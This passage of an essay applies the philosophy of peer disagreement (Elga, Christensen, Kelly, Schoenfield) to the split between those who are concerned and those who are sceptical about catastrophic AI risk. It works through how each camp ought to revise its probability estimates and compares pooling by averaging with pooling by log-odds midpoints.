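The obvious reply is that the camps started from different priors. In that case the concerned person has to compare the sceptic's estimate with the sceptic's own starting point. If the sceptic began at 1% and fell to 0.12% because of evidence she hasn't seen, she should drop from 20% to 2.9%. If the sceptic began at 0.1% and rose to 0.12%, the unseen evidence pointed slightly towards catastrophe, and she should rise to 23%. If the two have seen the same evidence and agree about its strength, their estimates differ only because their priors did, and she can stay at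 20%.

Different priors can justify holding firm, provided they account for the whole disagreement. In that case, the concerned person has no evidence that the sceptic hasn't already counted. She also has to explain why she should trust her own prior more than the sceptic's.

### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well placed to judge the question. Conciliation means moving one's view towards that of a peer who disagrees, and steadfastness means keeping one's view.

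Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that we should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as our own. Suppose you and an equally good adviser disagree on ten questions, and each time you remain 80% confident that you are right. Without checking any answers, you would expect to be right on eight of the ten and could conclude that you are the better judge. Elga considers this absurd. His rule, as the philosopher Benjamin Sherman quotes it, is that your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right in the circumstances of the disagreement.

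Elga argues that this doesn't require suspending judgement on almost everything interesting, because in messy real disputes our opponents are seldom our peers. In his example, which McGlynn (2007) summarises, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education, but they also disagree about many connected questions, so Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion before they discuss it.

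The AI camps could reason the same way, since they also disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could switch it off. This reasoning works only if the disagreements are separate. If most of them follow from one belief about whether AI will be like an agent or like a tool, then each camp is counting one disputed belief against the other several times. Joshi's argument about political packages also gives reason to be wary of concluding that opponents are wrong about everything. And experts and superforecasters were equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions, which makes them look like peers, at least on questions of that kind.

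In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen bases conciliation on a principle he calls Independence. When I decide how far to trust someone's opinion on a question, I shouldn't rely on my own reasoning about that question. Otherwise I could dismiss a whole field of experts as wrong just because they disagree with me. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's equal share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Even most opponents of conciliation agree that the first friend should then be hardly more confident in $43 than in $45.

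In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that giving a peer's opinion equal weight can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person, Right, judges it correctly, and a peer, Wrong, arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, regardless of who judged the evidence well. On Kelly's "total evidence" view, both the original evidence and the disagreement count, so Right should move less than Wrong.

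Christensen replies that equal weight is a rule for responding to the disagreement and isn't meant to correct people's other mistakes. Wrong is still irrational at 50%, having yet to correct the original error, while Right has reached 50% by responding rationally to evidence that happened to be misleading.

Kelly's view would let the AI camp that weighed the evidence better revise its opinion less than the other. Both camps believe they weighed it better. To use his view as a reason for holding firm, a camp has to rely on the reasoning that the other camp disputes.

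*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Independence and defends a revised version. In the AI dispute, it is also hard to know how much to set aside. The camps disagree about whether expertise on AI risk comes from building AI systems or from studying the arguments about safety. If they set that question aside too, they may have no way to decide who is a peer.

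### Whether the same evidence allows both answers

Permissivism is the view that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational credence, and uniqueness is the opposite view. If uniqueness is true and the camps share all their evidence, at least one of them has not responded to it rationally, and the argument for holding firm fails at its first premise. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* calls the same consequence for philosophy "very depressing".

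Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Palaeontologists read the same books and papers and still disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems unlikely that all but one group of them are irrational. Uniqueness, the opposing view, also implies that someone must see an exact number of black ravens before they can rationally believe that all ravens are black. Our general ability to reason doesn't seem able to fix that number at, for example, 28.

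The philosopher Roger White objects that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. He imagines two pills, one that makes people believe a claim and one that makes them disbelieve it. If the evidence permits both attitudes, taking a pill at random seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence. Schoenfield answers that people have epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are their prior and conditional probabilities. Part of having standards is thinking that they lead to the truth, so people who have them will expect to do better by applying them than by taking a pill that might override or replace them.

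This answer is correct, but anyone could give it. Measured by squared error, a person at 20% and a person at 0.12% each expect their own estimate to be more accurate than the other's, by the same margin of about 0.04. Schoenfield accepts that nobody can justify their standards without relying on them, and adds that defenders of uniqueness can't either. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that appealing to standards does not solve the problem.

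Schoenfield then asks what people should do on learning that their standards came from their community. Her example is a religious believer who discovers that she would have become an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. This could raise two worries, that the belief is irrational or that it is false. Schoenfield thinks only the first should lower the believer's confidence, as it would if she learned that someone had slipped her a drug that distorts reasoning. If the second were enough, it would also undermine the beliefs of a perfectly rational hermit, free of all influence, because he has no reason before he starts thinking to expect that his standards will lead him to the true answer instead of the other rational one. On this view, the believer may keep her belief if her community gave her rational standards.

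Schoenfield is less confident that this permission covers G. A. Cohen's case, in which a philosopher picked up his opinion at graduate school, because standards that people acquire as adults may conflict with their other beliefs. People often first meet the arguments about AI risk as students or at work, so their position is closer to Cohen's than to the believer's. And the permission applies only if the opposing view is equally rational, so a concerned researcher who relies on it can't also say that the sceptics are in denial.

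Schoenfield's view also has the odd consequence that you should refuse a pill that would change your standards but needn't worry if you find out that you took one long ago. Dorst argues that, unless the evidence is ambiguous, people should expect a foreseeable shift of this kind to make them less accurate, and he asks what would then distinguish it from motivated reasoning. So a student who expects a job in AI safety, or in an AI company, to change her standards has a reason to resist the change before it happens.

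### What each source of disagreement requires

Saying that both camps were rational does not explain why they disagree, which is the most useful thing to know. If only their priors differ, each camp should take account of any evidence the other has, and may then maintain whatever disagreement remains.

Different auxiliary beliefs require more revision. In the example of the repaired fault, the sceptic and the concerned person moved apart because one was 90% sure that fixes carry over to stronger AI systems and the other was only 10% sure. Suppose each learns that an equally sensible person holds the opposite auxiliary belief. If neither has any special knowledge about fixes, both should move towards 50% on that question. At 50%, the repaired fault has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they should return to their original 10% and 40% on whether advanced AI will be hard to control, and disagree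 only as much as they did before considering the fault.

When evidence is ambiguous, the remedy is to exchange the details. In a typical run of 100 coins, Haley finds words that prove 25 landed heads, and Thomas finds words that prove 25 landed tails. If they compare lists, they have little reason to expect the other 50 to favour either side, and their near certainty disappears. People who no longer remember the details can't do this, but they know which way their searches were likely to push them and should be less confident as a result.

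The camps have the clearest duty to revise their views when they disagree because of selected evidence, since each camp knows things the other doesn't, including flaws the other never looked for. Westfall discusses an objection by Emily McWilliams, who argues that a flaw people would notice if they cared to reflect counts against their belief even before they notice it. Westfall replies that this asks too much of people with limited time, though he agrees that a shallow look at welcome evidence may not be enough to justify a belief. Either way, once the other camp points out a flaw, people can no longer say they hadn't noticed it.

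If the camps differ in whom they trust, each should ask what its distrust is based on. The scientist Jill gave Ian's results only 40% of their proper weight because he disagreed with her. If that is her only reason for doubting him, under Independence she must give them full weight. If Ian's earlier results have failed to replicate, she can keep discounting his results, and he should want to know why.

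### Two ways to meet halfway

Camps that can't find the source of their disagreement might agree to compromise on a probability midway between their estimates, but the result depends on how they calculate the midpoint. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the midpoint in log-odds is about 1.7%.

| | Average of percentages | Midpoint in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 10% | 1.7% |
| Concerned person's odds | divided by 2.2 | divided by 14 |
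| Sceptic's odds | multiplied by 93 | multiplied by 14 |

To reach the average, the sceptic would have to move as far as if they had found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 93, even though the average is equally far from both estimates in percentage points. The average makes sense for someone who thinks that one of the two estimates is the right response to the evidence but can't tell which. The midpoint in log-odds makes sense if both people misjudged the strength of the evidence by similar factors in opposite directions. It is also the exact Bayesian answer if both started at 1.7% and then saw independent evidence.

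Each rule has a technical defect. Averaging the percentages gives a different result depending on whether the two people average before or after updating on new evidence. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, averaging first gives 25% and updating first gives 22%. The midpoint in log-odds is 4.9% in either order, but it depends on how we divide up the question. Suppose the concerned person's 20% consists of 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for human misuse of AI, and the sceptic's 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10%. Before any update, the midpoints for the two kinds of catastrophe add up to 1.0%, while the midpoint for the undivided question is 1.7%. The averages add up to 10% either way.

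Giving a peer's opinion equal weight can make someone more confident than either person was at first, rather than splitting the difference. Christensen imagines being 92% confident of something, after allowing for his own tendency to make mistakes, and then learning that a peer is 91% confident. He should probably rise above 92%, because the peer's agreement makes it less likely that he made a mistake.

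When people hold different pieces of the evidence, both the average of their probabilities and the midpoint in log-odds can be badly wrong. The readers who took their one-sided newsletters at face value ended up at 73% and 0.7%. The average of those is 37% and the log-odds midpoint is 12%, but all ten test results together support 5%.

The choice of scale can even matter more than the choice between conciliation and steadfastness. A stubborn sceptic who averages percentages, and gives the concerned camp's 20% a weight of only one tenth, ends up at 2.1%. That is higher than the 1.7% reached by a sceptic who gives both camps equal weight but averages log-odds.
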